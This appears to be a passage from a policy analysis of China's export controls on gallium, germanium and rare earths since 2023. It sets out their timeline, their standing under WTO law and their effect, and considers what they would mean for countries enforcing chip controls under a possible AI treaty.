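China dominates the supply of several metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and since 2023 it has restricted their export while the United States has tightened its chip controls. *China's Export Controls on Critical Raw Materials, Including Rare Earths* (Risse, Angeles and Asikainen, 2025) lists the measures up to October 2025. The IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium* gives the date the first took effect.

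| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| 3 December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle" |
| 4 April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium |
| 9 October 2025 | Announces licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths |
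| November 2025 | Suspends the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 controls for a year |
| November 2026 | Extends both suspensions for two months |

The December 2024 ban came one day after Washington announced new controls on chips and chip-making equipment, according to CSET's translation of the Chinese notice, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). In the notice, China also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes the Chinese materials on to an American organisation. China's October 2025 controls would have gone further, covering some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value.

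China paused the October controls after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. The pause now runs until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on gallium and the other materials until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). But the April 2025 licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and so does a ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

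China's ban on exports to the United States has much the same problems under WTO law as the sample clause, because it restricts exports and singles out one member. WTO members have also promised not to retaliate for a breach without authorisation. But the Chinese notice cites national security and non-proliferation rather than retaliation, so China would probably rely on the security exception. The United States would find it hard to object, because it denies that panels can review such claims.

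The effect of the controls is harder to judge. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Chinese customs data showed no exports of gallium or germanium to the United States that year, so direct trade had already ended before the ban. The earlier licence requirement may have been enough to stop it. Buyers can also adapt, for example by recycling scrap, as Japan does with gallium. *Do Export Controls Pay Off in the Long Term?* argues that controls on natural resources have a visible effect only in the short term. Rare earths may take longer to replace, because China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. Licensing also let China choose whom to hurt. In May and June 2025 it reportedly approved exports for suppliers to Volkswagen, General Motors and Ford.

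Compared with a WTO complaint, these controls were quick, required no proof of loss and had no upper limit. China could also offer to suspend them in a trade deal. Few countries could do the same, and a State N without a scarce export would have to rely on the WTO.

The risk to an AI treaty therefore depends mainly on who stays out. If China joined, as Scher and colleagues propose, the parties would avoid the most dangerous retaliation of this kind. If it didn't, the parties' chip factories would be an obvious target. The parties would need to stockpile the metals before the ban began and agree to share them. Otherwise, the first party to run short would be under heavy pressure to resume selling chips.
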